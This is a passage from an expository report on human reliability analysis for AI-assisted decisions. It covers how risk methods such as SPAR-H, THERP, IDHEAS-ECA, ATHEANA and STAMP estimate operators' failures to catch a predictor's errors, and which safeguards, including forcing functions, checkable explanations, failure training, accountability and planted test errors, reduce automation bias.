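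Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the fall. The doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than before, and skills built over thousands of examinations shouldn't fade in three months with that much practice. If AI did cause the fall, it more likely changed how the doctors searched. They may have become used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and looked less actively when it was off. That habit could be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out. A stronger test would randomly give some doctors access to AI and later compare the two groups' performance without it.

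Later evidence is stronger for failure to learn a skill than for loss of an established one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This is close to what Bainbridge feared for later generations of operators, although the developers were tested straight after a single task, with no chance to learn more on the job.

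### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

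The aircraft was still flying normally. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

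The captain had been resting and returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half into the emergency. He had less than three minutes to understand a situation that the two men at the controls had already misread. The manual operators Bainbridge described took at least fifteen minutes to get a feel for a process that was running normally.

The BEA found many causes besides the sudden handover from the autopilot. The co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They didn't connect the loss of speed readings with that procedure. Surprise and confusion weakened their division of tasks. The cockpit did not clearly show that the computers had detected conflicting speeds. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, may have made pulling up seem right. The stall warning also stopped when the measured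 speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action could seem to be causing the problem.

The bureau also criticised the wider safety system. Crews had repeatedly failed to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure in earlier incidents, and the organisations responsible had not identified or corrected this pattern.

The accident seems to reflect a lack of training rather than a loss of skill, although people often cite it as a case of deskilling. Nobody had taught the co-pilots the skill they needed, and they had had little chance to acquire it on routine flights because airliners normally cruise on autopilot. Even so, failure was not inevitable. The BEA studied other A330 and A340 flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and those crews had kept control, although few had followed the procedure.

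## How human reliability analysis estimates these errors

Analysts who prepare a nuclear plant's risk assessment have to estimate the probability of an operator's failure before it happens, whereas the investigators of Air France 447 could start from the crash. Human reliability analysis (HRA) gives the analysts a procedure for this, which the cooling-water pump example can illustrate.

### Defining the failure and breaking down the task

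Analysts begin by defining a human failure event, a specific failure by people that matters to the plant's safety. The definition must cover the situation, the task and the deadline. For example, the predictor reports that a pump is healthy although a bearing is failing, and the operators fail to recognise the fault and switch to the backup pump before the first pump stops. "The operator trusts the AI too much" would be too vague, because nobody could say whether it had happened.

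The analyst then lists what the operators have to do. They must open the vibration readings, compare them with the normal limits, conclude, despite the forecast, that the pump is failing, and start the backup. The level of detail depends on the method. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, dates from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann and goes down to single button presses and switches. SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, has only two categories, diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers everything from interpreting the readings to deciding to act, and action covers carrying out the decision. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out, since operators rarely act without deciding something first.

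Each category has a base human error probability (HEP), 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action figure comes from error rates for simple acts such as turning a dial. The task fails if either part fails, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and subtracts their product to avoid counting double failures twice. Under ordinary conditions this gives about 0.011, most of it from diagnosis.

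### Adjusting for the conditions

SPAR-H has eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (which includes displays and software), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each has a multiplier, which is 1 under ordinary conditions, higher when a condition makes failure more likely and lower when it makes failure less likely. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to change a multiplier only if they have evidence that the factor drives performance, and not to count one problem twice. If a fault takes a long time to diagnose because it is complex, the analyst should raise the multiplier for complexity or for available time, but not both.

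Suppose the bearing fails during a plant disturbance. High stress doubles the chance of a wrong diagnosis, the complexity of the situation doubles it again, and a badly arranged display multiplies it by ten. The combined multiplier is 40, which turns 0.01 into 0.40. Plain multiplication can't be right in general, because a combined multiplier of 500 would give a "probability" of 5. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors. If *M* is the combined multiplier:

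HEP = (base × *M*) / [base × (*M* − 1) + 1]

(0.01 × 40) / (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.40 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29

The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result stays below 1 however large the multiplier is. A base HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 40 gives 40 to 99, which is a probability of 40/139, or 0.29.

Under this rule, adding a third adverse factor can leave the estimate almost unchanged. Two adverse factors with multipliers of 10 and 5 give 0.50 without the correction. If a third factor doubles the combined multiplier to 100, the correction applies and the result is still 0.50. Whaley and colleagues present the correction as a remedy for products that would exceed 1. But an analyst who applied it only in those cases would get a lower estimate for worse conditions, with 0.99 from a combined multiplier of 99 and 0.505 from one of 101.

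Very small results are suspect too, and the same guidance suggests a floor of 0.00001 for any single HEP. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one per million hours, so if an analyst claimed an HEP of one in a million, the operator would be about as likely to fail by dying suddenly as by making a mistake. HEPs for actions after an accident has begun typically lie between 0.1 and 0.0001. To meet nuclear standards, a 94% accurate predictor would need a miss rate of one in 60,000, which is well below that range.

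For an AI predictor, the bigger worry is that the adjustments may move the HEP in the wrong direction. A forecast that arrives two days early gives operators far more time than the diagnosis needs, and a clear display of the pump's condition counts as good ergonomics. Both lower the calculated HEP. None of the eight factors covers how often the machine has been right before, although experiments with alarms and medical images suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. After an upgrade to a more accurate predictor, an analyst who followed the worksheet might lower the HEP when operators had in fact become more likely to miss a wrong forecast.

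### Dependence between the predictor and the check

The calculation so far assumes that the forecast has no effect on the operator's check. HRA accounts for such effects with dependence, the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. THERP defines five levels of dependence, which SPAR-H adopted. The formulas in the table give the chance of failing a second task after failing the first, where *k* is the chance of failing the second task when the first has no influence on it. The last column applies them to a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time and an operator who would miss 1% of its errors if the check were independent.

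| Dependence | Chance of failing the second task | With *k* = 0.01 | Predictor and operator both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

If the check is independent, one prediction in 10,000 becomes an uncaught error. Under high dependence, about one in 200 does, which is fifty times as many.

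Swain and Guttmann built this model for human tasks. Whaley and colleagues quote the handbook's definition, in which dependence exists between two tasks performed by one person or by different people. The last column extends the model to a predictor for illustration, which is not an established use of THERP. The column also covers only missed errors. If the operator wrongly overrode 1% of the correct predictions, these overrides would add 0.0099, nearly twice as much as the missed errors under high dependence.

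The formulas are poorly supported even for human tasks. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), a paper for the July 2026 PSAM risk assessment conference, points out that each formula raises *k* by a fixed share of the distance between *k* and 1: 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. Nobody documented a technical basis for these percentages. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

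Yang and Park estimate the percentage from experiments instead. If *w* participants fail the first task and *m* of them also fail the second, the degree of dependence is:

*a* = (*m*/*w* − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

The researchers applied this to students who started up a reactor in a simplified nuclear simulator. The estimates for the eight pairs of steps they list range from 20% to 100%. But only 12 to 16 students attempted each pair, and one of the 100% figures comes from a single student who failed both steps. The researchers call the analysis preliminary.

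The same formula can convert results from AI experiments into degrees of dependence. For the cancers that the AI missed in Taib and colleagues' breast-screening study, *k* is 0.29 (readers alone) and *m*/*w* is 0.61 (readers with the AI), so *a* is 45%, close to THERP's high dependence. One experiment with ten readers can't settle the value, but it is based on more evidence than the original 50% was.

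Analysts also have to decide when to assume dependence. THERP treats it as normal between the small steps of one task, but Whaley and colleagues consider it the exception between whole failure events. They want the analyst to identify a psychological link between the events, usually a misunderstanding of the situation that carries over from one to the next. Misleading feedback, masked symptoms and disbelief in the instruments can all sustain the misunderstanding, and new information can correct it.

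A wrong forecast could easily link several errors. An operator who believes the pump is in good condition because of the forecast may dismiss a vibration alarm, put off testing the backup and tell the next shift that nothing is wrong. These three failure events share one cause, so multiplying their separate HEPs would make the combination look far too unlikely. But an analyst who has already rated the display as poor because it showed a wrong forecast shouldn't also assume high dependence for that reason, since that would count the same problem twice.

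When people check each other's work, SPAR-H requires analysts to assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third. Whaley and colleagues say analysts often apply this rule too widely. It is meant for a checker who stands at the operator's shoulder, and dependence is likely when the two know and trust each other and the checker has no form to fill in. The rule doesn't cover software, but an operator's trust in a predictor could have much the same effect.

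### From the failure event to the plant's risk

In the last step, analysts add the failure event to the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. An event tree shows what can happen after an initial fault and branches wherever a safety measure may work or fail. A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes.

Suppose the pump develops a serious bearing fault once every two years, and the predictor reports a failing pump as healthy 1% of the time. If the operators miss the fault as well, the pump stops without warning and the backup has to start automatically, which fails 2% of the time. With an independent check, the expected number of times a year that the plant loses cooling flow in this way is:

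0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000001

That is once in a million years, compared with about 50 times with high dependence and 100 times with complete dependence.

The estimate therefore changes fiftyfold depending on whether the check is treated as independent, but only twofold between high and complete dependence. An analyst who can't estimate dependence precisely can still get a useful result by assuming the operator's check always fails. If the plant is safe enough at the resulting 100 losses of flow per million years, the uncertain HEP hardly matters for this accident sequence. Rejecting a correct warning would need a separate branch.

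The error may also enter the model earlier, during maintenance. Pump predictors often serve maintenance engineers, who have more time to think than control-room operators but can leave a hidden fault behind. If engineers accept a wrong forecast that the backup pump is healthy, the mistake may go unnoticed until the plant needs that pump. Bye notes that risk analysts call these type A failures, and that many analysts discuss whether they will become more dominant.

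### Errors of cognition and commission

In SPAR-H, an operator who never opens the vibration readings and one who opens them but explains them away have both failed at diagnosis. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that distinguishes failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. In IDHEAS-ECA, the first operator fails at detection and the second at understanding. The difference matters for AI predictors because a prompt to open the readings might help the first operator but not the second.

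Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, set out how the method estimates each kind of failure. Three factors determine the base HEP: how available and reliable the information is, how complex the task is, and how familiar the scenario is. Up to 17 others modify it:

HEP = [1 − (1 − *B*₁)(1 − *B*₂)(1 − *B*₃)] × [1 + (*W*₁ − 1) + (*W*₂ − 1) + …] / *R*

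Each *B* is the probability for one of the three base factors, each *W* is the weight of a modifying factor, and *R* allows for the chance that operators recover from the error. A wrong forecast fits reasonably well under unreliable information.

This method adds the effects of the modifying factors, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. Weights of 2, 2 and 10 raise the base HEP by a factor of 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, so 0.01 becomes 0.12. The same weights gave 0.29 in SPAR-H, even after the correction. In practice the two methods use different weights, so this comparison shows only the effect of adding instead of multiplying.

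It isn't clear how to combine the effects of influences such as stress and complexity. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods, who generally explained multiplication as a historical convention. Experiments that combined stresses such as heat and noise mostly found that the effects add, but many of these studies covered only one or two factors. The review also found no other method that separates base factors from modifying ones, and its results neither supported nor ruled out the separation. Anyone who adds a factor for AI therefore faces the same uncertainty about how to combine it with the others.

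ATHEANA, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, emphasizes errors of commission. In HRA, this term covers any wrong or unneeded action that makes the plant's condition worse, whether or not a machine suggested it, which is a broader meaning than in research on automation bias. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling because they believed, from a misleading indication, that the reactor system held too much water, when it was losing water. A risk model that lists only the actions operators ought to take omits such mistakes.

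Dawson (2007) compared three HRA methods in a master's thesis at MIT. ATHEANA stood out because analysts search for deviation scenarios as well as the standard cases that most methods concentrate on. For the pump, they would look for circumstances in which the forecast is both wrong and persuasive. A crew might have left a valve half closed after a repair, during a start-up unlike anything in the training data, and forgotten to enter it in the log. Suppose this combination arises in 1% of cases and misleads the operators half the time, while they err in only 0.01% of the other cases. The overall probability of error is:

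0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0051

The rare combination accounts for 98% of the total. An analyst who studied only typical cases would have estimated 0.0001.

Human reliability analysis (HRA) still does not fully account for these errors. *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) lists errors of commission among the gaps in HRA, along with a lack of validated models and data. Levine built three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link causes to effects and attach a probability to each link. The networks cover failures in gathering information, making decisions and taking action. Their probabilities come from nuclear training simulators, expert knowledge and the psychological literature.

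In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri used Levine's work to analyse the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX caused its MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots cut the electrical power to the tail's trim system, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

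The analysis divides the checklist the crew needed into five tasks and identifies 13 actual or possible crew failures. Nine involve carrying out an action, three involve making a decision, and one involves gathering information. In the model, high stress and poor attention raise the chance of operating the control column wrongly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. Trimming by hand was the most failure-prone task. MCAS was conventional automation, not a learned model, and Jafarli and Al-Douri leave it to future work to define how AI systems fail and how often.

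### What the methods leave out

An accident analyst already knows how the automation behaved. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI much harder to analyse in advance. Human reliability methods have fixed lists of task types and factors, and AI fits none of them neatly. Analysts could put it under ergonomics, complexity, training or even teamwork, if people ever regard AI systems as colleagues. But the methods' developers set the multipliers for these factors with other equipment in mind.

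The analysis also goes out of date when the system keeps learning. Suppose a model that predicts pump failures often misses seal failures, the operators know this, and the plant estimates their HEP on that basis. Engineers then retrain the model, which now catches seal failures but misses leaks. The operators keep checking the seals, and the old HEP no longer applies because the plant estimated it for a different task.

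Skogstad and colleagues also describe operators gradually losing their role in decisions while remaining formally in charge. This happens without anyone planning it, as operators rely on the AI more and understand it less. A single HEP can't represent this gradual change. If operators caught 80% of wrong predictions at the time of the plant's analysis and 30% two years later, their chance of missing one would rise from 0.20 to 0.70. Every accident sequence that includes the miss would become 3.5 times as frequent, even with no change to the equipment or the risk model.

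AI may have more indirect effects, such as changing how many people a plant employs, what training they need and how much standing their profession has. Automation can also add work. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, wrote that a last-minute runway change now requires resetting several systems, when a skilled pilot could once have worked it out faster alone. Skogstad and colleagues draw these concerns from experience and interviews, so they identify effects an analysis might miss but don't measure how much those effects matter.

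Bye, who wants the analysis to start from the person's role, is less worried about the human part. Digital automation may already have introduced new kinds of failure, and Bye doubts that AI will add more. This is plausible for many errors, since an operator can accept a wrong diagnosis from a neural network in much the same way as one from a rule-based alarm system. The argument applies less well to retraining, which can change an AI system's behaviour from one month to the next in a way that is not normal for conventional automation.

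Bye leaves open whether analysts can treat the human and the AI separately. The team-error formula uses a separate failure rate for each, and engineers can measure the predictor's without an operator. But the operator's chance of missing an error depends on the predictor's past record, the kinds of error it makes and how its display presents them, so the plant has to re-estimate this chance whenever any of these changes. An analyst who reuses an HEP from before the plant introduced the AI is in effect assuming zero dependence.

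The estimated probability of operator error also matters less if the plant's safety doesn't depend on it. Bye discusses restricting an AI system's inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it thoroughly for its intended use, with conventional safety systems to limit the damage if it fails. This is easier with a small model that always gives the same output for the same readings than with a language model, which can invent an answer.

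### Failure events for an AI predictor

Analysts have to define what counts as misusing a predictor before they can estimate how often people do it. The obvious candidates are following a wrong output and rejecting a right one, and each takes two forms for a pump forecast.

| Forecast | Pump's real condition | Operator's decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Failing | Leaves it running | Follows a wrong output |
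| Will fail | Healthy | Shuts it down | Follows a wrong output |
| Will fail | Failing | Leaves it running | Rejects a right output |
| Healthy | Healthy | Shuts it down | Rejects a right output |

The four errors need separate HEPs because a single figure for "AI-related error" would average over their differences. In the first row, nothing prompts the operator to look at the pump, while in the second, the forecast draws attention to it. The consequences also differ, since two of the errors can end in a loss of cooling and the other two in a needless shutdown.

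New performance shaping factors might include the predictor's past accuracy, the time since operators last saw it fail, the effort needed to check a prediction, and how recently operators did the work without the predictor. Each is plausible because it matches an effect in the experiments. But there seem to be no standard multipliers for any of them, and estimating them well would take a lot of data. It takes about 100 wrong predictions to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that operators miss. A 99% accurate system would have to make about 10,000 predictions to produce that many errors. A multiplier compares two conditions, so estimating one takes at least twice as much data.

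Research on decision aids that get worse without warning may supply some of the numbers. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that was at first right 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10% without any alert, and the researchers recorded whether people had reported a failure after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. They defined the detection threshold as the loss of reliability at which half the reports would come in.

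People detected smaller losses of accuracy the longer they monitored the aid. But from the middle of the session onwards, the loss had to be larger for people to notice it in the aid that had started at 90%. It should have been easier to notice in that aid, because a fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors in 100 trials by half, from 10 to 15, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by only a fifth, from 25 to 30.

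The reports also rose more steeply with the size of the loss when the aid had started at 90%. With the more reliable aid, people may have been better at telling large losses from small ones but wanted stronger evidence before reporting a failure. If such curves were extended to more accurate aids, an analyst could use them to estimate the chance that operators fail to notice a predictor's decline within a given number of forecasts.

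### Simulating the operator

Skogstad and colleagues suggest that AI could be a good occasion to adopt dynamic HRA, which replaces the fixed HEP with a computer simulation. The program takes a virtual operator through a scenario. At each step, it updates the plant's condition, the time remaining and factors such as stress, and randomly determines whether the step succeeds. After thousands of runs, the analyst counts how often the virtual operator failed.

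Such a program could include the effect of a predictor's good record. Under one invented rule, the operator at first checks 90% of forecasts, and each correct forecast lowers the chance of the next check by 0.5% of its current value. After nine correct forecasts in a row, the chance of a check is still 86%. After 99 it is 55%. The rule produces less checking with a more accurate predictor, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a dependence level. But the result depends heavily on the 0.5%. If each correct forecast lowered the chance by only 0.1%, it would still be 82% after 99. A simulation therefore needs behavioural data as much as a worksheet does, although it can combine them in ways that a worksheet can't.

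Existing HEPs may not suit simulation either. Herberger and Boring point out that SPAR-H values apply to whole tasks, while a simulation works with much smaller steps. If an analyst divides a task with an HEP of 0.01 into ten steps and gives each one an HEP of 0.01, the estimated chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, almost ten times the original estimate for the same task. According to Baweja and colleagues, dynamic methods are not yet in mainstream use in nuclear risk assessments.

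### The STAMP alternative

In their STAMP workshop slides, Shin and Kim (2026) argue for moving away from error probabilities. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a loss of control over a system rather than a chain of broken parts. Analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that cause harm when someone gives them, fails to give them, gives them at the wrong time or continues them for too long.

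Their case is the emergency cooling system of a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. It starts automatically eight hours after the reactor shuts down, unless the operators block it, and they can later release the block. If it starts needlessly, the reactor discharges coolant and the plant faces a long outage. If it doesn't start when needed, the core may be damaged. Shin and Kim identify four unsafe actions:

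- failing to block the system when the plant doesn't need it;
- blocking it when the plant does need it;
- failing to release the block when the plant needs cooling;
- releasing the block when it doesn't.

A conventional analysis would start with a predefined accident and one critical action, and produce a single human error probability (HEP). In the pump example, it could easily estimate the probability of failing to stop a faulty pump but omit the probability of stopping a healthy one.

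The list also raises the question of what the operators need to know. For the cooling system, they need plant readings, the time left on the timer, maintenance notices and clear criteria for blocking. Shin and Kim also include the disciplinary authority, because fear of blame may push an operator towards one decision. For the pump, operators would probably need the maintenance log and the date of the predictor's last retraining, neither of which has an obvious place on a SPAR-H worksheet.

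However, STAMP doesn't give probabilities. Analysts who have listed the four unsafe actions still don't know whether operators would wrongly block the cooling once in ten shutdowns or once in 10,000, so they can't tell which problem to fix first. Shin and Kim recognise that HRA specialists want to understand why operators take unnecessary actions, but work within risk assessments that require probabilities. This seems to hold back the use of STAMP. Their pilot study didn't test whether the approach finds dangers that a careful conventional analysis would miss, and the automation it examined was a timer, not an AI.

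### The case for keeping existing methods

The best argument for keeping human error probabilities is that a risk model needs a value for every event. If analysts can't estimate well how likely an operator is to follow a wrong forecast, and so leave that error out, they in effect set its probability to zero. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is better than that, as long as the analyst reports the uncertainty. Existing methods also let analysts compare the new error with familiar ones, such as failing to open a valve in time.

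Their long use is weaker support. Skogstad and colleagues note that analysts still take numbers from THERP and have applied it in many industries and to equipment that didn't exist in 1983. This shows that the method is adaptable, but not that the numbers were right in the new settings. According to Yang and Park's paper, some of the numbers never had a documented basis in the original setting.

Analysts can also combine STAMP with conventional HRA. They could use STAMP to list the unsafe decisions, turn each into a human failure event and then estimate its probability, using simulation for effects that build up over months. The estimates would have to be ranges. If an operator working alone would miss 1% of faults, THERP's low and complete dependence levels put the chance of missing a wrong forecast between 6% and 100%. A range that wide looks unimpressive in a safety case, but it is easier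 to defend than an untested estimate of 1%.

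## Which safeguards reduce these errors

Some safeguards help operators catch more wrong predictions, which raises the detection rate *d*. Others lower the wrong-override rate *o*, or preserve the skill that operators need when the predictor fails. A safeguard can easily improve one of these and worsen another. At 99% accuracy there are 99 correct predictions for every wrong one, so a safeguard that makes operators slightly more suspicious of every prediction may cause more errors than it prevents.

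### Judging before seeing the prediction

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think it through. For example, operators can record their own judgement of the pump before they see the AI's forecast.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other forcing functions with 199 people. Participants were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

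| Help | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| AI with an explanation | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| AI with a forcing function | 57% | 27% | 67% |

With the forcing functions, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions instead of 64%, and gave the right answer more than three times as often in those cases. They still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people apparently relied less on the AI when it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same criticism of forcing functions.

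That trade-off gets worse as the predictor improves. If the effects in the table stayed the same, a forcing function would add 19 correct decisions per 100 wrong predictions and lose about 5 per 100 correct predictions. The gain and loss would cancel at about 79% accuracy. At 99% accuracy, 10,000 predictions would lead to 19 more correct decisions where the AI was wrong and about 495 fewer where it was right. This is an extrapolation, since the five-point loss is an estimate and people may behave differently with a better AI. But it suggests using forcing functions selectively, for decisions where a missed error would be very serious or conditions in which the predictor is known to be weak. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 forecasts would also take more than eight hours.

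People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design is safest. With forcing functions, the share of people who got the whole task right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, a rise that was not statistically significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which none of three forcing measures reduced bias from AI recommendations.

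Judging first may also make people hold on to their own mistakes. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI help with diagnosis, gave some clinicians the AI's opinion first and others only after they had formed their own. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI scored 87% on its own, so clinicians had more to gain from its good advice than to lose from its errors. Even in Pesapane's mammography study, where the researchers planted wrong recommendations, judging first gave only slight protection.

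Recording a first judgement also helps an organisation estimate *d* and *o*, and gives operators regular practice at reading the evidence unaided.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will spot faulty reasoning and reject the prediction. This works only if people check each explanation against the evidence, which Buçinca and colleagues argue they rarely do. Instead, people form a general view of how competent the AI is, and they can think it more competent simply because it gives explanations. They then accept more of its suggestions, both right and wrong.

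Explanations can help when they make a prediction easier to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. It also cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it.

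For the pump, a list of the model's most important variables gives the operator little to check. A link to the vibration trace, with a mark where a worn bearing should produce a peak, lets the operator see whether the peak is there. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was not worth making at 99% accuracy, but it would be if the marked trace cut it to 30 seconds. This kind of explanation can raise *d* without raising *o* because it helps the operator tell right forecasts from wrong ones.

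This safeguard won't work for every prediction. A forecast based on a faint pattern across hundreds of sensors may have no feature that a person can check in 30 seconds. A simplified explanation could then be worse than none, because it would seem to justify a forecast that the operator still could not verify. This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from explanations.

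### Training with real failures

Operators can learn that a system can fail by being told so or by seeing it fail while they use it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two methods with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid then failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

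In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had experienced failures, 18% overlooked that fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. The students who had experienced failures had also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the others.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the difference between the groups almost disappeared, at 18% and 22%. The second group had learned from one real failure what it had not learned from the warning. In a plant, however, the first real failure could cause an accident.

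The training didn't help when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. Overall, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. One in five of these students had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues describe, had the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

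Training for the pump predictor should therefore include both missed failures and false warnings, since practice with one may not carry over to the other. It should also cover the kinds of error the current version makes. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), recommends new training whenever the software changes. That would be expensive for a predictor whose engineers retrain it every month, so a plant might reasonably limit the training to updates that change where the predictor fails.

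Teaching people about automation bias can also help, even if they don't experience a live failure. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students did a simulated flight task alone or in pairs. Their monitoring aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 2.59 for those who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect on its own, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member.

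None of these measures reduced omission errors. After the lesson on automation bias, people still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although they knew their other instruments were always accurate. This helps explain why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. Both can make it less common, but a plant still needs some other protection against the remaining errors.

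### Holding operators accountable

People who expect to justify a decision may look harder at the evidence. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but not if the researchers had made them accountable.

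The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable in an experiment had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more, but the experimenters had not created that feeling, so it may be more common among careful pilots. Professionals also answer for their decisions every day, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

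Accountability can also make one kind of error more common. If managers investigate every pump failure but never a needless shutdown, operators have a reason to act on every warning and to shut down pumps that the predictor correctly classifies as healthy. They would catch more of the failures that the predictor misses, but *o* would rise. Reviewing a sample of decisions before anyone knows the outcome would put more weight on how operators used the evidence.

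HFES argues that it is wrong to hold users accountable for an AI system's performance when they often can't know its limits, and wants developers to be liable instead. Both can still be responsible for different failures. An operator can be accountable for ignoring a clear vibration reading, and the developer for a predictor that fails without warning during start-up.

### Planting test errors

Airport security uses threat image projection to make rare targets appear more often. An X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, then reveals that it was a test after the screener responds. Screeners therefore get regular feedback on whether they spot threats, and their managers can measure how many they catch.

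Laboratory evidence suggests that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback can help. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several other methods failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, but people given this practice kept a better standard of judgement through longer periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

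The signal-detection model from earlier shows both the benefit and the drawback of planted errors. Suppose a predictor makes 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, and operators also see 1,000 planted errors. The share of wrong predictions they see rises from 1% to about 10%. If *d′* is 2 and operators adjust fully to the new rate, their treatment of the 10,000 real predictions changes as follows.

| | Real errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
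|---|---|---|
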